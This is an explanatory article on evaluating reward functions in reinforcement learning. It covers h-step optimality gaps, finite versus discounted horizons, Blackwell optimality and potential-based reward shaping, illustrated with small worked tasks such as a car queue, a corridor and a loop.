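# Evaluating reward functions by optimality gaps over finite horizons in reinforcement learning

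## Rewards, policies, values and horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At every step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A designer writes the reward function, which assigns a reward to each action in each state. A learning algorithm then shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever produces the most reward over time. Mistakes in the reward function lead to mistakes in behaviour, so designers need ways to check the function before training. One check measures how much more reward the designer's intended action leads to than each alternative over the next h steps, and the result can depend on h.

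### States, actions and values

Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is at most 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

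*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car in a slow queue, nine slots from the exit. The driver can stay in the queue or overtake. Staying moves the car up one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it up one slot with probability 0.8, but also has a 0.1 probability of a collision, which ends the run. Otherwise, the car stays where it is. Reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns any. The expected immediate reward is therefore 0.5 for staying and 0.8 for overtaking at the last slot before the exit, and 0 for both at the other eight slots.

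A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. For example, "never overtake" is a policy. The target policy is the one the designer wants the agent to learn. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s, even if the policy assigns a different action there, and follows the policy afterwards.

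The h-step action value Q_h(s,a) is the same quantity, except that it ignores everything after step h. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives a recursion for it:

Q_0(s,a) = R(s,a)

Q_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q_{h−1}(s′, π(s′))]

The E averages over the possible next states s′. The immediate reward counts in full, and the rest is the value from s′, where the policy chooses the action and there is one fewer step to count.

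In this example, the car is at the last slot before the exit, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the policy is never to overtake. A car that fails to move up stays at the same slot, so each row of the table follows from the "stay" entry in the row above.

| h | Rewards counted | Q_h for staying | Q_h for overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
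| 3 | 4 | 0.9375 | 0.8875 |
| no limit | all | 1 | 0.9 |

Overtaking is the better action if the driver counts only one reward. The two actions tie at three rewards, and waiting is better from four on, because a queue that moves half the time eventually gets the driver through, while overtaking risks a wreck that ends the trip. The difference between the two columns is the h-step optimality gap.

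### How to count the steps

From here on, an h-step value includes the h+1 rewards from steps 0 to h. The literature has no settled convention. Devidze uses "0-step" when only the immediate reward counts, but elsewhere describes the same case as a time horizon of 1. Shao's *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025) sums from 0 to T, so a horizon of T includes T+1 rewards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sums from 0 to H−1, which gives exactly H rewards.

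Counting one reward more or less can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) shows a task with three routes out of the start state. The routes lead to loops that give rewards of 2, 10 and 11 respectively at every step forever, and the loops with larger rewards take longer to reach. The text reports totals of 6, 0 and 0 for h = 5, so the agent should choose the loop with reward 2, but the figure labels the same comparison h = 4. The totals fit h = 4, because that loop's rewards start at step 2 and steps 0 to 4 include three of them. The formula in the text sums from step 0 to step h, so h = 5 includes a sixth step, when the middle route gives its first reward of 10. The totals then become 8, 10 and 0, and the agent should take the middle route.

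### Where the agent stops looking and where the task stops

The word "horizon" can mean lookahead or task length. Lookahead is how many steps ahead an agent considers each time it chooses an action, though the task may go on for longer. Task length is the number of steps after which the task ends and no later rewards count. Kaelbling and colleagues present these as two ways of using the same finite sum of rewards, and they lead to different behaviour.

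When the task length is fixed, the best action can depend on the time left. Put the car at the last slot again, with one step to go before the road closes. Overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying with 0.5, so the driver should overtake. With two steps to go, a driver who stays first, and overtakes only if the queue hasn't moved, gets through with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking on both steps gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Now the driver should stay. The slot and the reward function are the same as before, and only the clock has moved. (The switch comes earlier than in the table because the driver here makes the best move available afterwards, where the table held the driver to never overtaking.)

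Backward induction finds such plans by solving the last step first, then using that solution to solve the step before it, and so on back to the start. This gives a separate decision rule for each number of steps remaining. Values also depend on time in a finite-horizon task, but not in a discounted, endless task whose rules stay the same (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*).

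When a task has a real deadline, the state should include the remaining time. Without it, the agent can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, even when they call for different actions. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the inputs of an agent that controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward. The agent learned to leap and fall as its time ran out, which gained it a little extra distance. This behaviour is correct if the task really ends at that moment, but wrong if the robot should keep hopping. Many training runs stop at a time limit only because the experimenter wants fresh starting points.

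An agent with a fixed lookahead instead solves the h-step problem from its current state, takes the first action of the plan, discards the rest and solves again at the next step. Engineers call this receding-horizon or rolling-horizon control. Because the agent always looks the same distance ahead, it follows one rule throughout and always takes the same action in the same state. *Stochastic control up to a hitting time* (2008) derives this rule for a class of control problems, treats it as suboptimal for the full problem, and estimates how much it loses. An agent can also plan this way when the process never ends, as in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022).

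A plan can lead to harm beyond its lookahead. Lee gives the example of a cart rolling towards a wall. At 1 metre per second, with braking of at most 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 0.25 metres to stop. A plan can avoid the wall at every step it covers and still leave the cart too close to stop in time.

A toy problem that Pardo and colleagues call Last Moment shows the difference between the two kinds of horizon. In state A, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of −1 at every further step. The run lasts T steps. An agent that tracks the time left stays until the final step and then jumps, for a total of 1. An agent with a fixed lookahead does worse. If it counts only the immediate reward, it jumps at once and ends with 2 − T, which is −8 in a ten-step run. If it counts two rewards, its best plan is to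 stay now and jump on the next step, but it makes the same plan at every step and so never jumps. A longer lookahead doesn't help unless the agent also shortens it as the deadline approaches. A designer who tests a reward function over ten steps therefore has to know whether the task ends after ten steps or the agent only looks ten steps ahead.

### Discounting as a soft horizon

Tasks with no known end are usually modelled with no cut-off and a discount factor γ below 1, largely because this makes the mathematics easier, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 at every step has the same total value as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted rewards of 1, which is 10 at γ = 0.9, 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The discount factor can also represent the probability of surviving each step, in which case an agent with γ = 0.95 gets 20 steps on average.

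This horizon is soft, because rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.95 the first 20 steps hold about 64% of the total weight, and a reward at step 20 still counts for 36% of its undiscounted value, so a large enough reward far beyond the horizon can change which policy is best. In the task with three loops, γ = 0.9 gives a soft horizon of ten steps and totals of 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5 for the loops with rewards of 2, 10 and 11. The loop with reward 2, which ranked first under the five-reward count, now ranks last by a wide margin. The loop with reward 11 ranks just below the loop with reward 10 because it starts one step later. Shao calls this greater weight on early rewards discounting bias, and gives it as a reason to prefer an undiscounted finite sum when a task has a known endpoint.

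Discounting is more like a fixed lookahead than a deadline. The expected number of remaining steps is the same however long the agent has been running, so the best action in a state never changes with time. If an agent treats Last Moment as endless and discounts its rewards, no value of γ makes it wait for the final step. It jumps immediately if γ is below one half and never jumps if γ is above one half.

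### Why designers replace a reward

The original reward for the car specifies the task exactly, but learning from it is slow because it gives a reward only at the exit. The agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the exit, and even then the reward does not show which earlier moves helped. Devidze describes both problems, rare feedback and late feedback, and notes that in the worst case learning slows exponentially with the delay. Designers therefore often substitute a reward that gives feedback along the way. They want the new reward to be informative, meaning that a learner finds the target policy readily, and invariant, meaning that any policy optimal under it is also optimal under the original.

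Invariance is easy to lose. Devidze cites a textbook case in which a robot rewarded for collecting garbage discovers that it can earn more by making garbage to collect. On a clean floor, tipping out the bin earns no immediate reward, so a designer who counts only the first reward will not notice the fault. The gain appears only when the designer also counts the later steps, when the robot picks the garbage up again.

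A short horizon can also make a usable reward produce bad driving. Suppose the designer gives the car a reward of 1 for every slot it gains, so that the agent has something to learn from at every position. Over one step, overtaking earns 0.8 on average and staying earns 0.5, at all nine slots. Over a whole run with no deadline and no discounting, a driver who never overtakes collects all nine rewards, and one who always overtakes collects about 5.2 on average. An agent with a long horizon therefore waits instead of overtaking, while an agent with a one-step horizon always overtakes and crashes in about two runs out of three.

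## Two small tasks in which the verdict on a reward changes with the horizon

To check a reward function against a target policy π, a designer can take one state at a time and compare the target action with each alternative. Devidze defines the h-step optimality gap of action a in state s as the target action's lead after h steps:

δ_h(s,a) = Q_h(s,π(s)) − Q_h(s,a)

In both terms, the agent follows π after its first action. The gap is positive when the target action has the higher return and negative when a does. For the car at the last slot, with "never overtake" as the target policy, the gap of overtaking is −0.3 at h = 0, zero at h = 2 and 0.05 at h = 3. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten, so the size of a gap means little except relative to the size of the rewards.

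The h-step gap tests one departure from the target policy, after which the agent goes back to it. The policy gap compares whole policies:

G_h(s) = max V_h^π′(s) − V_h^π(s)

Here V_h^π(s) is the value of s under π, counted over steps 0 to h. The maximum is over every policy π′, including policies whose choices depend on the number of steps left. The policy gap is never negative, because π is one of the candidates, and it is zero when no policy has a higher value than π over that horizon. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, judges agents by the same difference, divided by the length of the agent's life. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, instead uses "policy gap" for the difference in return between two policies that disagree at one state, a quantity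 closer to the h-step gap.

Two tasks show how these quantities behave. Neither involves chance, and both use γ = 0.95.

### The corridor

Five cells lie in a row, and the agent starts in the first. There it can take a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or walk on. In the other cells it can only walk. The first four walks give no reward, and the fifth, at step 4 (counting from 0), gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer wants the agent to walk.

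Taking the coin is worth 1 at every horizon. Walking is worth 0 if the horizon ends at step 3 or earlier, and 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.145 once it includes step 4. The gap of "take" is therefore −1 for h = 0 to 3 and 7.145 from h = 4 on. A designer will conclude that this reward teaches the agent to grab the coin if they test it over four steps, but will find nothing wrong if they test it over five.

The right response to the −1 depends on which kind of horizon produced it. If the task really ends after four steps, the agent can't reach the prize, so taking the coin is correct and the designer should change the target policy. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent on a task of this first kind, a grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in two corners and three steps per run. Given the time left as an input, the agent learned to head for the nearest goal when it could get there and to stay put when it couldn't.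 If instead the task continues and the agent only looks four rewards ahead, the target policy is fine, and the designer needs a longer lookahead or a different reward. Potential-based shaping can provide such a reward and, by a result of Devidze, raise the corridor's gap to 7.145 at every horizon.

A longer horizon doesn't always make the target action optimal. If the corridor were longer and the prize came at step 44, its discounted value would be 1.05, slightly more than the coin's. At step 45 it would be 0.99, and "take" would be the better action at every horizon.

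### The loop

The loop task has one state and two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, while "Tick" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in the same state. A contractor who earns a small daily fee and a bonus on completion faces roughly this choice. The designer wants the job finished, so the target policy is to finish at once.

At h = 0 the gap of "tick" is 10 − 1 = 9, which favors the target action. At h = 1 an agent that ticks can finish on the next step, so ticking is worth 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5 and the gap is −0.5. The gap stays at −0.5 for every longer horizon, because the agent returns to the target policy after one tick and the run is over by step 1. This reward therefore looks right only at h = 0, the same horizon at which the corridor's reward looked wrong.

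If ticking once before finishing beats finishing now, ticking twice does better still, so considering only a single departure understates the policy gap. The best policy over steps 0 to h ticks h times and finishes on step h, for a total of 20 − 10 × 0.95^h. Finishing at once is worth 10, so the policy gap is 10(1 − 0.95^h).

| h | Corridor: gap of "take" | Corridor: policy gap of walking | Loop: gap of "tick" | Loop: policy gap of finishing |
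|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 7.145 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 7.145 | 0 | −0.5 | 4.01 |
| no limit | 7.145 | 0 | −0.5 | 10 |

In the corridor, the two measures carry the same information because the agent makes only one real choice. In the loop, the agent can repeat the same advantageous departure. It gains 0.5 on the first tick, 0.5 × 0.95 on the second, and 0.5 × 0.95² on the third, and the policy gap is the sum of these gains.

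A policy can also pass the one-departure test and still be beatable. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent to tick forever. Over steps 0 to 20, ticking throughout earns 13.19 and finishing at once earns 10, so the gap of "finish" is 3.19 and the reward seems to support the target. But an agent that ticks until step 20 and finishes there earns 9 × 0.95²⁰, or 3.23, more than one that ticks throughout. The test at h = 20 misses this because it only tries finishing on the first step. The policy gap at a given horizon is guaranteed to be zero if no gap is negative at that horizon or any shorter one, in any state. This follows by backward induction. If the target action is best when one reward is left to count, then following the target after the first step is optimal when two are left, and the same reasoning extends to longer horizons. This result is one argument for scores that combine gaps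 over several horizons, such as Devidze's.

The loop's reward is easy to repair with a larger bonus for finishing. If finishing gives a reward of F, the gap of "tick" from h = 1 on is F − (1 + 0.95F), which is positive when F is above 20, the value of ticking forever. With a bonus of 21, the target action leads at every horizon, but by only 0.05 from h = 1 on.

### Endless postponement

An agent that replans at every step with a fixed lookahead of h never finishes the original loop if h is 1 or more. As in Last Moment, it makes the same plan at every step and carries out only the first action. Here the plan is to tick h times and then finish, so it always ticks.

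With a fixed task length, an agent that tracks the time left finishes on the last step. In an 11-step task, this earns 14.01, while finishing immediately earns 10. The replanning agent, if it ignores the deadline, ticks 11 times and earns 8.62.

In an endless task the same behaviour is optimal, because ticking forever is worth 20 and no policy achieves more. The designer should then attribute the failure to finish to the reward function, which gives more reward for delay than for completion. In the 11-step task the reward function still rewards delay, but the failure to finish on the last step comes from the lookahead.

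Economists and decision theorists call an agent time-inconsistent when it makes a plan and later, with no new information, prefers another. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) credits Strotz with showing in 1955 that, if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, plans stay consistent only when the weights fall geometrically, as 1, γ, γ² and so on. A fixed lookahead breaks this pattern, since a reward just beyond the window has zero weight today and positive weight tomorrow. A fixed deadline causes no such change, because the steps remaining before it keep the same weights relative to each other.

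*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) explains why the agent can't keep a fixed lookahead if we try to correct it by having it predict its own later choices. To predict tomorrow's choice, the agent must consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is one day beyond today's. Predicting the next day's choice adds another day, and so on without end.

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) also found postponement in a small task. At any step, a planning agent could collect 4, or it could choose the other action six times in a row and collect 1,000. It knew the rules of the task, searched ten steps ahead and replanned at each of 200 steps. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's weight falls as 1/(1 + κd) with its delay d. With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the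 4 now and start the long route next. It earned 792, while an agent that kept to the long route earned 33,000. With geometric discounting and the same ten-step search, the agent always followed its plan for the next step, so a cut-off need not cause trouble in every task. The agent still had to search far enough ahead, and Lamont and colleagues put the minimum at seven steps.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) sees the choice of horizon as a problem because a theory of ideal agents should not contain an arbitrary number. In his example, an agent can earn l days of holiday with √l consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and work gives none. The best plan for an agent with a known lifetime of 110 days is to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it alternated two days of work with four of holiday, only two thirds of its days would be holidays. As the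 lifetime grows, the best length of work before the first holiday grows too, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns no reward. Hutter's heading for this is "Immortal agents are lazy", where "lazy" refers to the days without reward, which here are the work days.

Both agents postpone the payoff forever, but Hutter's does far worse by its own reward. The loop agent collects a tick every step, and with discounting no agent can do better. Following the optimal plan at each lifetime leads Hutter's agent to the worst possible result.

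Hutter considers the alternatives and finds a problem with each. A fixed lifetime is right when it is known, but it usually isn't. Discounting brings back an arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ). A lookahead that grows with the agent's age avoids this, and Hutter suggests that people do something similar, seldom planning further ahead than they have already lived. But Hutter warns elsewhere that a moving horizon can produce very poor policies. In the loop, a growing lookahead changes nothing, since any lookahead of 1 or more leads to a tick. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a central problem for planning or would matter little as long as the horizon was large enough.

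### How far to count

The sign of the gap settles at h = 4 in the corridor and at h = 1 in the loop. In a larger task a designer can't read this off, but can bound how much the uncounted rewards matter. Suppose no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value. Stopping at step h leaves out the rewards from step h+1 onwards, and the most they can add to or subtract from an action value is

R_max(γ^(h+1) + γ^(h+2) + …) = γ^(h+1) R_max/(1−γ)

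The gap is a difference between two action values, and the two errors can point in opposite directions, so

|δ_∞ − δ_h| ≤ 2γ^(h+1) R_max/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 10, the right-hand side is 400 × 0.95^(h+1), which first falls below 1 at h = 116. With γ = 0.99, it first falls below 1 at h = 756. If the designer also knows that no reward is negative, both errors have the same sign, so the factor of 2 disappears and h = 103 is enough at γ = 0.95.

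Once the measured gap is larger than the bound, extending the horizon cannot reverse the gap's sign. In the corridor, the bound drops below 7.145 only at h = 78, long after the sign has settled, and in the loop it drops below 0.5 at h = 130. The bound is conservative because it allows for a case that few tasks contain, in which one action leads to the largest reward forever and the alternative leads to the largest penalty forever.

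*The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Huang, 2013) shows with three states that a small final gap can take a very long time to appear. One action gives a reward of 0 now and 1 at every later step, which is worth 19 at γ = 0.95. A second action gives 19(1 − e^(−M)) at once and nothing afterwards. The first action is better for every M, but only by 19e^(−M). With M = 10 its advantage is less than 0.001, and its return doesn't exceed the second action's until h = 195. With M = 20 this takes until h = 390. Increasing M can delay the switch indefinitely without adding a state.

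### Planning-horizon theorems

So far the agent has returned to the target policy after its first action. Planning-horizon theorems instead assume an agent that plans optimally for the steps it has. They are also called turnpike theorems, a name from economics that compares the agent to a driver who, on a long enough journey, joins the toll road early because it is fast and leaves it only near the destination.

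Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof that in discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, every action that is best for a long enough finite task is also best for the endless one. In the endless task, Δ is the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action falls short of the best one. It is above zero because there are finitely many states and actions. As k, the number of steps still to come after the present one, grows, the k-step values approach the endless ones, and from some K on the two differ by less than Δ/2 in every state. An error that small can't make up a shortfall of Δ, so an action that is non-optimal in the endless task can't be best in the finite one with K or more steps to come.

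The smallest such K is 4 in the corridor and 1 in the loop. An agent with a T-step task in the loop therefore follows the endless rule (tick) for the first T − 1 steps and departs from it on the last.

The converse of the theorem does not hold. If two actions are equally good in the endless task, a finite plan will use one of them, but one of the two may be wrong at every finite horizon. The theorem also concerns the agent's optimal actions, which may have nothing to do with the designer's goal. In the loop, for example, planning settles quickly on the action the designer did not want.

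Finding K in a given task may take a lot of computation. The standard method, value iteration, is backward induction extended to longer and longer horizons. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) states that value iteration finds an optimal policy for the endless task after a number of rounds at most polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the number of bits needed to write the task down, and 1/(1−γ). This is compatible with Feinberg and Huang's example, because a very small difference between rewards takes many bits to write. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that computing an optimal policy for a finite horizon n, with n written in binary, is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for the general problem must take exponential time on some inputs. A designer who wants the exact policy gap over a very long horizon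 faces the same kind of calculation.

### Blackwell optimality

All of this takes γ as given, but there is often no good reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.99. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) retell the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of two policies. Unless that difference is zero everywhere, it equals zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, there is some γ below 1 above which their ranking never changes.

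*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the range of discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The corridor and the loop have two segments each. In the corridor, the agent should take the coin when γ is below 0.562, where 10γ⁴ = 1, and walk when γ is above it, so walking is Blackwell-optimal. In the loop, the agent should finish when γ is below 0.9 and tick forever when γ is above it, so finishing is not Blackwell-optimal. A designer who set γ = 0.85 in the loop would see a positive gap at every horizon, but only because future rewards are discounted too heavily for the agent to gain by delaying.

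The last crossing can lie very close to γ = 1. Denis considers an agent that can either stay where it is for a small reward ε per step or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. Staying is better when ε is greater than γ^H. With ε = 0.1, the crossing is at γ = 0.562 for H = 4, as in the corridor, and at γ = 0.977 for H = 100. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore stays when H = 100. Just above the crossing, the two options have almost the same value, so, as Denis points out, a learner with a small error in its estimates can still choose the wrong one.

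Randomness in a task can lengthen the horizon required. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) cite tasks with n states in which the soft horizon 1/(1−γ) must grow like 2^(n/3) before the discounted optimum is guaranteed to be Blackwell-optimal. At that rate, a task with 60 states needs a soft horizon of about a million steps. They derive their own bounds by comparing policies that differ at a single state, the same kind of comparison used in the h-step gap. Their polynomials stay small because they don't need to compare policies that differ at several states.

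### When there is no discounting

If a task must end within a known number of steps, the discount factor can be 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in such tasks a Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal for the undiscounted sum. The corridor is an example, since walking earns 10 and the coin earns 1.

In a task that need not end, the truncation bound is useless at γ = 1, because 1/(1−γ) is infinite. The undiscounted loop has a policy gap of exactly h, which grows forever, although the sign of the gap of "tick" stays at −1. In some other tasks, even the sign keeps changing. Suppose the target action leads to rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the alternative gives 1.5 once and then 1 at every step. Without discounting, the target action's lead is 0.5 at h = 0, −0.5 at h = 1, 0.5 at h = 2, and it keeps alternating. Both actions average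 1 per step in the long run, so comparing their average rewards doesn't separate them either.

With γ = 0.95, the target action's lead still alternates in sign at first, but it is positive at every horizon from h = 70 on and approaches 0.013. The target action is better for every γ below 1, so it is also Blackwell-optimal. Any discount therefore settles the comparison once the horizon is long enough, but without one the result depends on whether h is odd or even. Discounting does not settle an exact tie, which would occur at γ = 0.95 if the alternative's first reward were about 1.513 instead of 1.5. The lead would then approach zero and keep changing sign.

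Piunovskiy proves a turnpike theorem for undiscounted tasks, on the condition that one more step eventually adds the same amount to the best total from every state. The early decisions in a long task then have the best possible long-run average. The condition can fail when the task is periodic, and Piunovskiy gives an example in which the optimal move never settles on one choice as the task gets longer. An agent walks down a line towards zero, and the run ends when it passes zero. A plain move gives a reward of 2 and covers two places. A risky move gives slightly more, say 2.25, and covers two or three places with equal probability. The plain move is optimal from even positions above zero, but the risky move is better from odd positions, however long the line, even though the plain move gives more reward per place covered (1 against 0.9). From an odd position, a jump of three puts the agent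 on an even position, from which plain moves reach zero exactly and allow one more move before the run ends.

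## Potential-based shaping and the gap at every horizon

If an agent can't look far enough ahead to see the corridor's prize, the designer can reward progress towards it. This is called reward shaping, and careless shaping creates new faults. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100. Each move, forwards or backwards, earns −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move, a forward move earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1. The rider then gains 1 on every round trip and, without discounting, does best never to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

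### The shaping theorem

Potential-based shaping avoids the fault by taking back on a backward move whatever it paid for the forward one. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and no discounting, shaping adds 3 to the reward for a forward move and subtracts 3 for a backward move. These cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is still −2. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that in an infinite-horizon discounted task, the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original for any choice of potentials.

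The reason is that the added terms cancel along any run. Over N steps through states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, they add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends, and γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows. Every policy's return from s_0 then falls by the same amount, Φ(s_0), so the policies keep their order. Every action value in a state s falls by Φ(s), which leaves the infinite-horizon gaps unchanged. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, not only for optimal ones, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

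*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also gives the converse. If the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions or rewards, only additions of this form are sure to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward. A designer who knows the task has more freedom. In the corridor, the designer could raise the coin's reward from 1 to 8 and walking would still be optimal, although no choice of potentials produces that change.

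The theorem concerns the infinite-horizon gap. At a finite h the potentials do change the gap, because the telescoping sum stops before its last term has vanished:

shaped gap = δ_h(s,a) + γ^(h+1) × (expected Φ after the target action − expected Φ after a)

Here "after" refers to the state the agent is in when the count stops. Shaping therefore credits each action with the potential of the state it leads to, and a good potential can make up for the rewards that a short count leaves out.

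### The optimal value as the potential

The best potential for this purpose is V*(s), the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s under the original reward. Write Q*(s,a) for the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and δ*(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a) for the original infinite-horizon gap. The shaped reward is then

R(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = −δ*(s,a)

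The first two terms on the left are Q*(s,a) by definition. An optimal action therefore gets a reward of 0, and any other action immediately gets a negative reward equal in size to its full long-run loss.

An agent that takes action a in state s and then follows an optimal policy receives −δ*(s,a) on the first step and 0 on every later step, so its total over any h steps is −δ*(s,a). If it takes an optimal action first, it receives 0 on every step. The h-step gap is therefore δ*(s,a) for every h, which is Proposition 1 of *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues, 2021).

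In the corridor, V* is 8.145 in the first cell, 8.574 in the second, then 9.025, 9.5 and 10, and it is 0 once the episode is over. After shaping, taking the coin earns 1 − 8.145 = −7.145. Walking earns 0.95 × 8.574 − 8.145 = 0 in the first cell and 0 in the next three, and the last walk earns 10 − 10 = 0. The shaped reward therefore no longer includes the prize, only a penalty for taking the coin. The gap of "take" was −1 for h = 0 to 3 before shaping and is 7.145 at every h after shaping.

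The same calculation works when outcomes are random. For the car in the queue, without discounting, V* is 1 at all nine slots, because a driver who never overtakes always gets through in the end. At every slot, the shaped reward is 0 for staying and −0.1 for overtaking, where 0.1 is the probability of a collision. At the last slot, shaping raises the gap at h = 0 from −0.3 to 0.1, so even an agent that counts only the immediate reward stays.

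A drawback of the method is that it makes rewards dense. In the queue, shaping increased the number of slots with a non-zero reward from one to all nine. In general, every state with a non-optimal action gets a non-zero entry. Devidze and colleagues looked for sparser rewards because, they argue, people find such dense ones hard to interpret.

Shaping does not repair the loop, where the original reward makes the designer's target policy suboptimal. There V* is 20, the value of ticking forever, so the shaped reward is 0 for ticking and 10 − 20 = −10 for finishing. The gap of "tick" at h = 0 changes from 9 to −10, and from h = 1 on it stays at −0.5. The designer can therefore now see the fault by looking at a single step.

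The derivation also works for a target policy that isn't optimal, if the designer uses that policy's value as the potential. In the loop, finishing immediately has value 10. With Φ = 10, the shaped reward is 0 for finishing and 1 + 9.5 − 10 = 0.5 for ticking, so the gap of "tick" is −0.5 at every horizon, including h = 0.

### When the task really ends

In a task of N steps, the telescoping sum keeps its last term, so the shaped return equals the original return plus γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). All policies share the starting state, so Φ(s_0) doesn't affect how they rank. But the final state depends on the agent's actions, so γ^N Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best.

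*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows this with two goals, each of which ends the run. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first earns 1,000γ after shaping, and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

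Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends. A state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. An earlier proposal was to drop the shaping term on the final move, but then the potentials of the states just before the goals cause the same problem. Giving every ending the same potential is not enough either. If both ways out of the corridor had a potential of 50, taking the coin would be worth 1 + 0.95 × 50 = 48.5 and walking would be worth 8.145 + 0.774 × 50 = 46.8 (before subtracting the shared Φ(s_0)), because the coin ends the run sooner and the 50 is discounted less.

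If the corridor task itself ended after three steps, the coin would be the best the agent could get. A designer who kept the potentials computed from V* for the full corridor would then train the agent to walk instead of taking the coin.

| Reward | Total for taking the coin | Total for walking three steps | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | take |
| Shaped with V* of the full corridor | −7.145 | 0 | walk |
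| The same, with the final potential set to zero | −7.145 | −8.145 | take |
| Shaped with the optimal values of the three-step task | 0 | −1 | take |

In the second row, the agent that walks ends in the fourth cell and gets credit for its potential of 9.5, which represents a prize it will never collect. Setting the final potential to zero restores the correct order, but the penalty of 9.025 that does so comes only on the third step, so an agent that counts only the first one or two rewards would still walk. The last row avoids this by using a separate optimal value for each number of steps left. Walking then incurs a penalty of 1 on the first step, and "take" leads by 1 at every horizon within the task.

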